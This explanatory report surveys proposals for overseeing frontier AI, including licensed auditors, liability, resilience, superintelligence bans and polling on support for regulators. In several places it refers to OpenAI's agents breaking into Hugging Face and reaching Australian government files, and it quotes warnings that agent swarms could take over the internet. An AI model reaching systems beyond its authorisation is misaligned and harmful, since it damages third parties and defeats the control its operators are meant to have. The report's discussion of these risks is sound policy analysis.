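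A legal duty to be audited prevents a company from dropping audits when they become inconvenient, but it will not by itself make the auditors independent, for the reasons seen in Gujarat. Annual audits are better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models, because a company could train, release and withdraw a model between audits.

Some researchers want governments to license the auditors. In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (2023) proposed that a government set the required results, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and license private organisations to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy the services of a licensed organisation but could choose which one. The organisations would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed. The FRONTIER Act's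 licensed assessors are a similar idea.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have made certification voluntary for AI developers. Those certified by a state-approved private body would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries caused by their AI. Many companies would seek certification to get that defence. But if the certifier was too lenient, people harmed by the AI could lose their chance of compensation as well as the protection of a proper audit.

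Credit rating agencies show how licensed private evaluators can fail. American regulators officially recognised the main agencies, and banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. Government recognition made the ratings more influential but not more accurate. A licensing scheme for AI would need to stop developers from choosing the most lenient verifier, perhaps by assigning verifiers to them, and would need officials who could tell when a verifier had done poor work.

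Another proposal is to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund it through fees. It writes rules, examines the firms, and can fine or expel them from the business. The industry supplies the expertise, but a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, knows this system well because he chaired the SEC during Trump's first term.

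The accord is a small step towards such a body, because its signatories promised to meet regularly and set standards. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump said the companies would be "policing each other". Rivals are well placed to recognise a dangerous shortcut and have a commercial reason to expose it. However, competitors who agree to delay their products may violate antitrust law. Amodei has asked the government to waive the restrictions for cooperation on safety, and Martin says it is unclear whether Trump agreed to this by signing the accord.

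FINRA also has advantages that an AI version would lack at first. The law generally requires firms that deal with the public to join, so expulsion puts them out of business, whereas an AI company could leave a voluntary body. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and no single one can dictate its rules. An AI body with six members would find it much harder to punish any of them. Even FINRA has missed serious wrongdoing. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that at least five sources had warned its predecessor between 2003 and 2005 about a suspected fraud at Allen Stanford's firm. Stanford went on to cheat investors out of about $7 billion.

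## The case against a new oversight body

Some people oppose any new oversight body for AI, for opposite reasons. One group thinks existing law already deals with the harm AI does, and that a new body would slow useful work without making anyone safer. The other thinks committees and inspectors are too weak, and that their approval would make development that ought to stop look respectable.

### Relying on existing law

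In remarks quoted by Encode, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes America's approach to computing as "ex-post and responsive", meaning that companies release products without asking permission, and agencies and courts act if something goes wrong. He calls the principle "permissionless innovation". According to R Street's *The high price of regulating AI*, people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. Thierer also points out that the United States went through the digital revolution without a "Federal Internet Agency", and he considers a Department of AI equally unnecessary.

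The argument against a new body is strongest where AI does a familiar kind of harm. A bank that rejects loan applicants because of their race breaks the law whether an employee or a model makes the decision, and banking regulators know how to investigate such cases. A new AI agency would first have to learn about banking, medicine and hiring. In testimony to a House committee, Thierer cited a 2024 statement by the Massachusetts attorney general that the state's laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security apply to AI as they do to anything else.

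The Trump administration took a similar line in September 2026, after Dario Amodei and other AI executives called for a slower pace. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (CityNews, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’*, 2026). In the same post he said the government already had vast criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, the Greek news site Newsit reported. Five days later he suggested that the existing criminal and civil justice system could handle bad behaviour (Ma, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*, 2026). When he announced the White House accord, he told reporters that "we automatically have regulation" through the Justice Department and the FBI, the Associated Press reported.

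The June executive order names some of the laws he may have in mind, including those on computer fraud, identity fraud and wire fraud, according to Pillsbury. These laws suit a criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's network, but they are a poor fit for the Hugging Face break-in. The computer fraud law mainly punishes intentionally entering a system without permission, and nobody has shown that OpenAI intended its agents to do that.

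The administration supports some new AI laws. In five of the seven parts of its legislative framework, it asks Congress for federal action on subjects such as child safety and AI-enabled fraud, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan*. It mainly resists regulation of frontier model development, which most of the proposed oversight bodies would monitor.

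### What lawsuits can and cannot do

Several states have already sued OpenAI under existing law. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". On 16 November, California sued over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

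The states did not need a new agency to bring these cases. A lawsuit lets them demand internal documents, and a judge can award damages or order a company to change its product. Other developers may become more careful because they fear being sued. But California filed its suit four months after the break-in, and a judgment could take years.

The states' lawsuits against tobacco companies show that liability can achieve a lot but can take decades to do so. In 1998, more than 40 years after researchers linked smoking to lung cancer, the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, restrict their advertising and open internal files to the public.

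In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and rules. Liability has the advantage when companies understand the risks better than officials do. It is also cheaper to run, because courts deal only with cases in which somebody claims to have been harmed. Regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for all the damage it might cause, or might never be sued.

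AI developers may be unable to pay for the worst accidents, even though they understand their models better than officials do. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point. Its value to society is

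0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

If the developer could pay at most $100 billion, and has an even chance of escaping liability, the measure saves the company only

0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $0.5 billion

A developer that considered only its own costs would therefore reject the measure if it cost $1 billion, even though it is worth $5 billion. Liability works much better for smaller harms, such as bad medical advice to one customer, because the company can pay in full. Compulsory insurance could help with larger harms, but insurers would have to price a disaster that has never happened.

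Existing law can also discourage caution. Ma reported that on 18 September subscribers sued several AI companies, alleging that the companies' agreement to slow down broke antitrust law and would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs said they did not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

### What officials can know in advance

Opponents of licensing doubt that officials can tell which models are safe. AEI argues that if developers with full access to their own models cannot predict or eliminate errors, a government certificate offers "at most a false sense of security". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, made a similar point in July about the models the government had evaluated, withheld and then allowed back on the market. It said nobody knew what had made them too dangerous to release or what would make them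 safe enough.

Officials may also fail to foresee which uses will be valuable. Thirty years ago no lawmaker expected the internet to support so many small online businesses, according to a commentary in the Washington Examiner. If people had needed permission for each new use, officials might have refused some of the best ones without anyone knowing what had been lost.

But an AI regulator would only have to test for a few specific dangers, not foresee every good use. Just Security argues that hacking ability is testable enough to serve as a regulatory threshold, and less contested than a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon. A successful break-in to a test network is good evidence that a model is dangerous, but a failed attempt tells evaluators much less, because a better prompt might have succeeded. The objection is therefore much stronger against a body that certifies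 models as safe than against one that can stop a model shown to be dangerous.

The administration also argues that regulation helps China. Trump called the push for limits a "SICK conspiracy" that pleases only China. But China requires checks on public chatbots before launch, and these have not stopped its developers from competing. The argument is stronger against rules that would delay research, which the Chinese checks do not cover.

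Trump rejects international oversight on similar grounds. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that in his 22 September speech to the UN, he spoke against a "globalist scheme" to control AI and compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he has called a hoax. A week later he explained his reluctance to cooperate with China by saying "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" That makes sense if the lead is secure and accidents stay within the country that causes them, but one accident has already crossed borders, when OpenAI's agent reached Australian government files.

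The administration's record also weakens its case. Trump cited its treatment of Anthropic as proof that it could stop a company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. But it did so by imposing export controls on Anthropic's newest models before they had caused any known disaster, whereas Thierer describes a system of punishment after the fact. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that relying on laws written for other purposes creates a "regulatory debt", because each improvised fix makes the next problem harder to solve. They want Congress to create an expert agency with powers over safety testing, competition and data protection. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that the export controls moved decisions about who may use a model from open politics into national security.

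Thierer's allies could answer that this is a reason to limit the president's powers rather than create another agency. Congress will have to choose in 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects many new members to want strict rules but thinks the threat of a veto could produce a lighter law, since overriding one takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

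### Resilience instead of control

Some researchers would put more effort into preparing society for dangerous AI than into controlling who has it. RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and recommends making it the central goal of AI policy. A hospital, for example, could fix software flaws faster and keep paper procedures in case its computers fail. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether a person or an AI designed them.

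Critics of new regulators sometimes cite Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet. But their position differs from Thierer's. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it "must become central". They also expect AI to transform society, and say institutions need "serious reforms" to keep serving their purpose. They criticise both people who rely mainly on slowing AI down and people who defend existing institutions as they are.

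AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* sets out the argument against strict controls in more detail. It calls measures "extraordinary" to the extent that they restrict activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, and bypass normal lawmaking. It argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, since the techniques are widely known and rivals can match a frontier model within months.

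Governments that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict models that anyone can download, license new releases, and possibly even control the movement of researchers. These measures might delay the spread of such abilities by a few months. Society would do better to prepare for when they are widely available.

The essay is more convincing about finished models than about new ones, because training at the frontier still depends on chips that governments can control. Defenders can also benefit greatly from a few months to repair the flaws that a new model finds. The essay accepts that voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give them this time, which would make a testing body part of a resilience policy.

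Resilience also needs somebody to organise it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than its operators can protect against the risks. A power company bears only part of the cost of a blackout, so it may spend too little on preventing one unless a regulator requires more. The term is also vague. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to resilience, but the more than 50 experts who gave their views for ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* could not agree on a definition. Resilience is also little help against a disaster from which nobody recovers, which is what most worries people who want a ban.

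### Proposals for prohibition

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research while keeping current, safe uses of AI.

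Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an American version, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 23 September 2026. The bill would impose prison terms of up to 20 years on people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" on companies.

| Proposal | What it would ban | When the ban could end | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it | Not stated |
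| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above a fixed amount of computation, and some AI research | When development can continue without catastrophic risk | An international body and the member governments |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence permanently; other advanced AI development temporarily | For other advanced AI, when a new federal agency has rules and a review process | A cabinet-level Department of AI |

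Supporters of a ban base their case on the size of the danger. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. On that view, no existing safety plan would work, so checking that a laboratory has followed its plan would not make the project safe. Investors and the public would also take a licence to mean that somebody competent had found the project safe. AEI objects to certificates on similar grounds but draws the opposite conclusion.

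Sanders compares the industry's slowdown to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. His office also points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or delay development if it became unsafe, and says none has taken meaningful steps to honour this. (OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns later that month.)

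A partial measure can reduce pressure for stronger action. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which had spread radioactive fallout and alarmed the public. They moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. But the treaty also helped lead to the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* similarly describes easier-to-pass AI laws as less useful in themselves but possible stepping stones to stronger ones.

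Whether a regulator lends approval to dangerous work also depends on who bears the burden of proof. If developers must show that a model is safe before they train it, and none can, licensing has the same effect as a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the October statement, similarly described it as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. In practice, licensing differs from a ban because officials can grant a licence under pressure, whereas lifting a ban would require a new law or treaty.

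### The body that a ban would need

None of these proposals would work without an organisation to enforce it. The October statement does not say who would decide that scientists agree or that the public is ready. The Sanders-Casar bill would create one of the most powerful AI regulators anyone has proposed. The regulator would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and approve advanced systems before companies could deploy them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

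That department would first have to decide what the ban covers. The sponsors' one-page summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, while their press release describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Some models already on sale could arguably meet the first definition.

MIRI's draft avoids some of this difficulty by limiting computation instead of intelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. It would also place any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s under monitoring. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second for each chip, a group just small enough to escape would take

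10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years, to reach the banned level. This makes secret training very slow, but 16 such chips cost only about $500,000 in 2025, so inspectors would have to monitor many universities and ordinary companies as well as the big developers. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, accepts that verification would be difficult, particularly when inspectors have to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

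Restrictions on research would be even harder to enforce. The draft includes them because a better training method could produce a dangerous model without breaking the limit on computation. But a new method can be described in a short paper or a conversation, and no register of chips would reveal it. In the United States, such restrictions could also conflict with the Constitution. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about encryption software that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

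A ban would also cost far more than ordinary oversight if the danger turned out to be smaller than the ban's supporters fear. In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman cite a projection of $10.3 trillion in American AI investment between 2025 and 2032. They also see a contradiction in Sanders's plans, because he has separately proposed giving the public a half stake in the leading AI companies, and a ban would reduce the value of those companies. Supporters of a ban would reply that the investment is worthless if it ends in human extinction.

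## How many people want an oversight body, and how firm that support is

Most people disagree with both groups of opponents. In nearly every recent survey, about 60% to 90% of respondents supported government regulation or independent oversight of AI. Fewer pollsters have asked specifically about a new oversight body, and the bodies they described differ considerably.

### The main results

In September 2026, 74% of American voters favoured creating a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026). Stagwell, a marketing company, owns the polling firms that run this monthly survey with a research centre at Harvard. The survey usually samples more than 2,000 registered voters online, according to HarrisX's *Our Partnerships*. The word "bipartisan" may have raised the result by reassuring people who would not trust an agency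 run by the other party. Some of the 74% may not support the Department of AI proposed in the Sanders-Casar bill, because it would sit in the president's cabinet.

In February 2026, researchers at the University of Maryland asked about a federal agency that would "monitor new AI programs and try to anticipate potential problems", define best practices, recommend policies and enforce regulation. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that 80% supported it, including 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. The researchers later surveyed 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, and support was at least 75% in every one.

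The highest figure comes from Britain, where 89% of respondents supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, TechRound reported. The survey was commissioned by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society and wants stronger rules. Britain has no regulator dedicated to AI, so this would be a new body. The word "independent" is attractive, though, and may have raised support.

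Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) had already found support on this scale in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, where 86% of Australians wanted a new government body for AI, similar to the agency that regulates their medicines.

Two large American surveys asked about oversight without naming an oversight body. In late September, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI companies should have "to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes and 9% said no (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked how much the government had done to regulate AI, and 65% chose "too little", 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much" (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 2026).

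Annenberg's figure is lower partly because the survey offered an answer for people who were content with the present situation. The figure also deserves more weight than most because Annenberg used a probability-based panel instead of volunteers.

Few pollsters ask about specific oversight powers, but Verasight did in June. According to its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of Americans supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment, and 80% supported letting the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk, including 45% who strongly supported this.

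| Pollster or source | Respondents and dates | What they supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagwell | Registered US voters, September 2026 | A bipartisan government agency to regulate AI | 74% |
| Program for Public Consultation | 2,509 US adults, 11–26 February 2026 | A federal agency to monitor AI and enforce regulation | 80% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, in TechRound | Nationally representative UK sample | An independent regulator with enforcement powers | 89% |
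| Noetel and colleagues | 1,141 Australians, January–February 2024 | A new government body for AI | 86% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 US adults, 24–27 September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 US adults, 17 February–20 March 2026 | The view that government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, 18–19 June 2026 | Federal power to block the release of a risky system | 80% |

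Quinnipiac's question paired safety standards with slower development, which most Americans want anyway, so it was a less demanding test of support than it appears. In the same poll, 47% said American companies should slow down, and another 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until it was possible to evaluate their safety. KSAT's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in October, 64% told the polling centre AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Asking people to accept a tax rise or a delay to new medicines would have been a harder test.

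Many Americans care about falling behind other countries in AI, the argument that the Trump administration uses most against safety rules, but most still put safety first. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to keep competing with China, but 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that when Reuters and Ipsos asked a similar question that month, 73% said safe and responsible development was more important, and 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was.

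### People without an opinion

The share of people in favour also depends on what pollsters do with those who have no view. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute asked American voters about a federal agency to regulate AI. Only 56% were in favour, but just 14% were against, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The other 30% took neither side. Among people who did take a side, support was

56 / (56 + 14) = 80%

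which is exactly what the Maryland researchers found in 2026. The apparent growth in support since 2023 may therefore be partly an effect of how each survey handled the undecided. Some questions in the Harvard poll seem to leave no room for them. Its November question on Iran, for example, split voters 49% to 51%.

When pollsters do offer "not sure", many people choose it for questions about who should be in charge. Verasight asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety, and 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation, while only 1% were unsure whether the government was doing too little. Many people evidently want more regulation but haven't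 decided who should provide it.

### Eight ways to ask about oversight

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll is the most useful test of wording, because it included eight different questions about federal oversight.

| Question | Format | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Forced choice | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | Support or oppose | 71% | 13% |
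| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | Forced choice | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | Forced choice | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | Forced choice | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | Support or oppose | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | Forced choice | 62% | 24% |
| Federal national-security testing | Support or oppose | 59% | 23% |

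The 78% result comes from a question with lopsided options. According to the AI Policy Institute, the standards option required guardrails to stop people from using AI to create bioweapons and to keep AI from evading human control. The no-regulation option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Some respondents may have chosen standards because they wanted protection from bioweapons, without thinking much about regulation.

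Required review won 65% support against voluntary review, and government-led standards won 62% against company-led ones. These choices are closer to the real dispute in Washington, where the June executive order offers voluntary review and the White House accord leaves standards to the companies. The two results are therefore a better guide than the 78% figure to how voters might see a bill that replaced the voluntary arrangements.

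National-security testing had the least support, mainly because only 56% of Democrats supported it, compared with 65% of Republicans. The Trump administration would run the tests, which may explain why some Democrats who want oversight rejected this form of it. If so, support for a federal regulator could rise in one party and fall in the other whenever a new party wins the presidency.

Even here supporters lead by 36 points. The margin of error on that lead is about 7 points after adjusting for the poll's weighting, so sampling error cannot explain it. Support is weaker among voters under 35, only half of whom preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters.

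The institute campaigns on AI safety, and Axios described it in 2023 as favouring a cautious approach to AI deployment. Its choice of questions reflects this, since it asked voters about bioweapons and loss of control but not whether they would accept paying more for a service or waiting a long time for a useful product. It does publish its full wording, so readers can judge the questions themselves.

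University pollsters have found somewhat lower support with plainer questions. In March 2026, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 2026). *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reported that 58% of Americans agreed the government should regulate AI strictly. The word "strictly" probably put some people off, but the agree/disagree format may have pushed the result up, because people tend to agree with statements put to them. Both surveys found majority support without mentioning bioweapons.

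TechNet, which represents technology companies, commissioned a poll on different questions in June 2025. Most of the more than 1,000 voters surveyed worried about China overtaking the United States and preferred a national framework to state-led regulation, according to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025). A year later the AI Policy Institute found that only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let the states act until Congress passed a law, and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. The two polls are compatible, since people can prefer a national law and still want state laws until there is one. But either side in the debate over overriding state laws could quote one of the polls as evidence.

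### When the alternative changes

The institute's questions about data centres show how much a poll result can depend on the alternative offered. When voters had to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no rules specific to AI, the ban won by 57% to 21%. The institute then kept the wording of the ban but changed the alternative to data centres whose AI systems would have to meet safety, security and transparency rules, with protections for workers such as retraining. Support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centres.

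The effect was even larger for AI itself. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Support for the ban fell 42 points, to 21%, when the alternative was mandatory standards. A campaigner for a ban could accurately quote the 63%, but presenting it as the share who want a ban above all else would be misleading.

These shifts do not mean that voters have no real opinions. Their answers fit a consistent order in which standards come first, a ban second and no regulation last. It is also possible to work out how many people must have held to standards throughout. If 78% chose them over no regulation and 66% chose them over a ban, the smallest possible overlap is

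78% + 66% − 100% = 44%

So at least 44% of voters chose standards both times. The true share is probably higher, because the same kind of person is likely to prefer standards in each case.

Another weakness of forced choices is that some people want both options. In May 2026, Fox News let voters assign responsibility for AI regulation to more than one group. It found that 54% thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility, and 51% thought the federal government should, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). In a September survey by CBS News and YouGov, most Americans also wanted companies and government to manage AI together, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

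People still lean towards the government when the choice is between government regulation and companies regulating themselves. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), conducted in mid-October after the White House accord, found that nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia preferred that the federal government do more to regulate AI. Among Republicans, 61% agreed even though a Republican president had brokered the accord, so party loyalty alone does not explain their view. But people who want more government regulation do not necessarily want a new agency. When another poll let Americans name the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, only a third included a new agency.

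### What happens when people hear the other side

Support can be shallow if people have heard only one side of a debate. The Maryland researchers address this with public consultation surveys, which give respondents a briefing and arguments on both sides. Respondents say how convincing they find each argument before giving their own view. Experts from both sides check the text beforehand to make sure it is accurate and contains the best arguments.

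The researchers first did this for AI in February 2024, with 3,610 registered voters. Several proposals concerned AI programs that make important decisions about people, for instance in hiring, banking and health care. After hearing both sides, 81% wanted these programs to pass a government test before use, and 77% wanted the government to be able to audit them. Overall, 74% supported a new federal agency for AI, as did 68% of Republicans, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

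The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on a survey of another 1,202 adults in summer 2025. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against tests and audits convincing, including the claims that too much caution would hurt innovation and that companies could deal with risks faster than the government. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 79% supported tests and 78% supported audits.

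Many people must therefore have supported the tests despite finding an argument against them convincing. If 69% found such an argument convincing and 79% supported the tests, at least 48% did both. For an argument that convinced 59%, the figure is still at least 38%. These respondents had considered a drawback and decided it mattered less than the benefit, which makes their support firmer than a quick "yes" to a pollster.

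Support also changed little over time. Support for tests was 81% in the first survey, 79% in the second and 78% in February 2026. Support for audits was 77%, 78% and 74%. The programme describes briefings and arguments for its earlier surveys but not for the 2026 one. If respondents in 2026 saw no arguments, hearing both sides appears to make little difference to support for these policies. The comparison is rough because the first survey covered registered voters and the later ones covered all adults. The researchers also chose their 2026 questions from policies that both parties' voters had supported before, so the series was likely to find agreement.

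None of these surveys had a control group that gave its opinion without a briefing, so they show what people think after hearing both sides, but not how many changed their minds. The respondents were also volunteers from online panels. The questions about tests and audits concerned programs that make decisions in areas such as hiring and health care, where the effect on ordinary people is easy to picture. Opinions about licensing a frontier model might be less settled.

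A political campaign also tests support much more severely than a balanced page of arguments does. Public support for President Clinton's health care plan fell from 59% in September 1993 to about 40% the following summer, after insurers and other opponents advertised heavily against it. A bill to create an AI regulator would probably face well-funded opposition too, and opponents would have specific details to attack, such as the regulator's budget and the choice of its first director.

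### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly gives people more time to think than a survey does. Organisers select a small group of residents, often by lottery. The residents hear from experts over several days, discuss the subject and write recommendations. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a larger sample before and after similar discussions to measure how opinions change.

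In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute brought together 50 members of the British public as the Citizens' Biometrics Council. They discussed technologies such as facial recognition and recommended stronger laws, minimum standards and an independent body with the authority to oversee their use. Three years later, the People's Panel on AI followed events around Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its 11 members asked for a global body that would govern AI and include citizens alongside governments, companies and researchers.

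Both groups wanted some kind of body, but they are weak evidence of how many people in Britain would agree. Even a random sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 points, and organisers can influence a small group by their choice of speakers. The recommendations are more useful for showing what people ask for once they have thought about the subject. The People's Panel wanted ordinary citizens to help run the body, a feature that the large polls on AI regulators leave out.

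Deliberative polls have larger samples but have mostly dealt with other questions. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held discussions with more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about how chatbots should behave, such as what sources they should draw on. The discussions did not cover who should oversee the companies that make chatbots.

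Workshops about a particular AI tool are easier to find. Nesta, a British innovation charity, ran some on Magic Notes, a tool that writes up social workers' conversations. Beforehand, 13% of participants were satisfied with the existing social care process. Afterwards, 74% thought the tool's benefits outweighed its risks, TechRound reported. The two figures come from different questions, so the gap between them does not measure a change of mind. In a separate survey for Nesta, 52% of British adults wanted the public involved before AI is used in public services, while 20% would leave the decision to technical specialists.

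### How much people care

People can support an AI regulator without ever thinking about it when they vote. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. Only 7% included AI in December 2025. The figure rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the fastest growth of any issue that year, according to the project's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

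That put AI level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation and the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%). AI would probably fare worse if respondents could pick fewer issues. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument in May and June, just 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

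In the same poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Since 25% of voters thought this but did not rank AI as a top issue, about 2% thought it and did rank AI as a top issue. So about 7% of the people who thought extinction was likely (2 out of 27) ranked AI as a top issue, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did. Saying that extinction is likely may express vague unease rather than a belief that guides behaviour. People may also give priority to problems that affect them now, or that they think politicians can solve.

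AI looks much more important in surveys that ask about it alone. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of American voters call it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Respondents could call a plan important without giving up a plan for something else. The question also combines regulation with jobs, so someone who cares only about jobs would agree. In Stagwell's *July Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026), 53% of voters said they would be more likely to support candidates who favoured slowing AI down, but people are not very good at predicting how a single issue will affect their vote.

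The November 2026 midterm elections gave little sign that AI decided many votes. In the Harvard poll, midterm voters most often named inflation and the cost of living as the most important factor in their choice (23%), followed by democracy and jobs (10% each).

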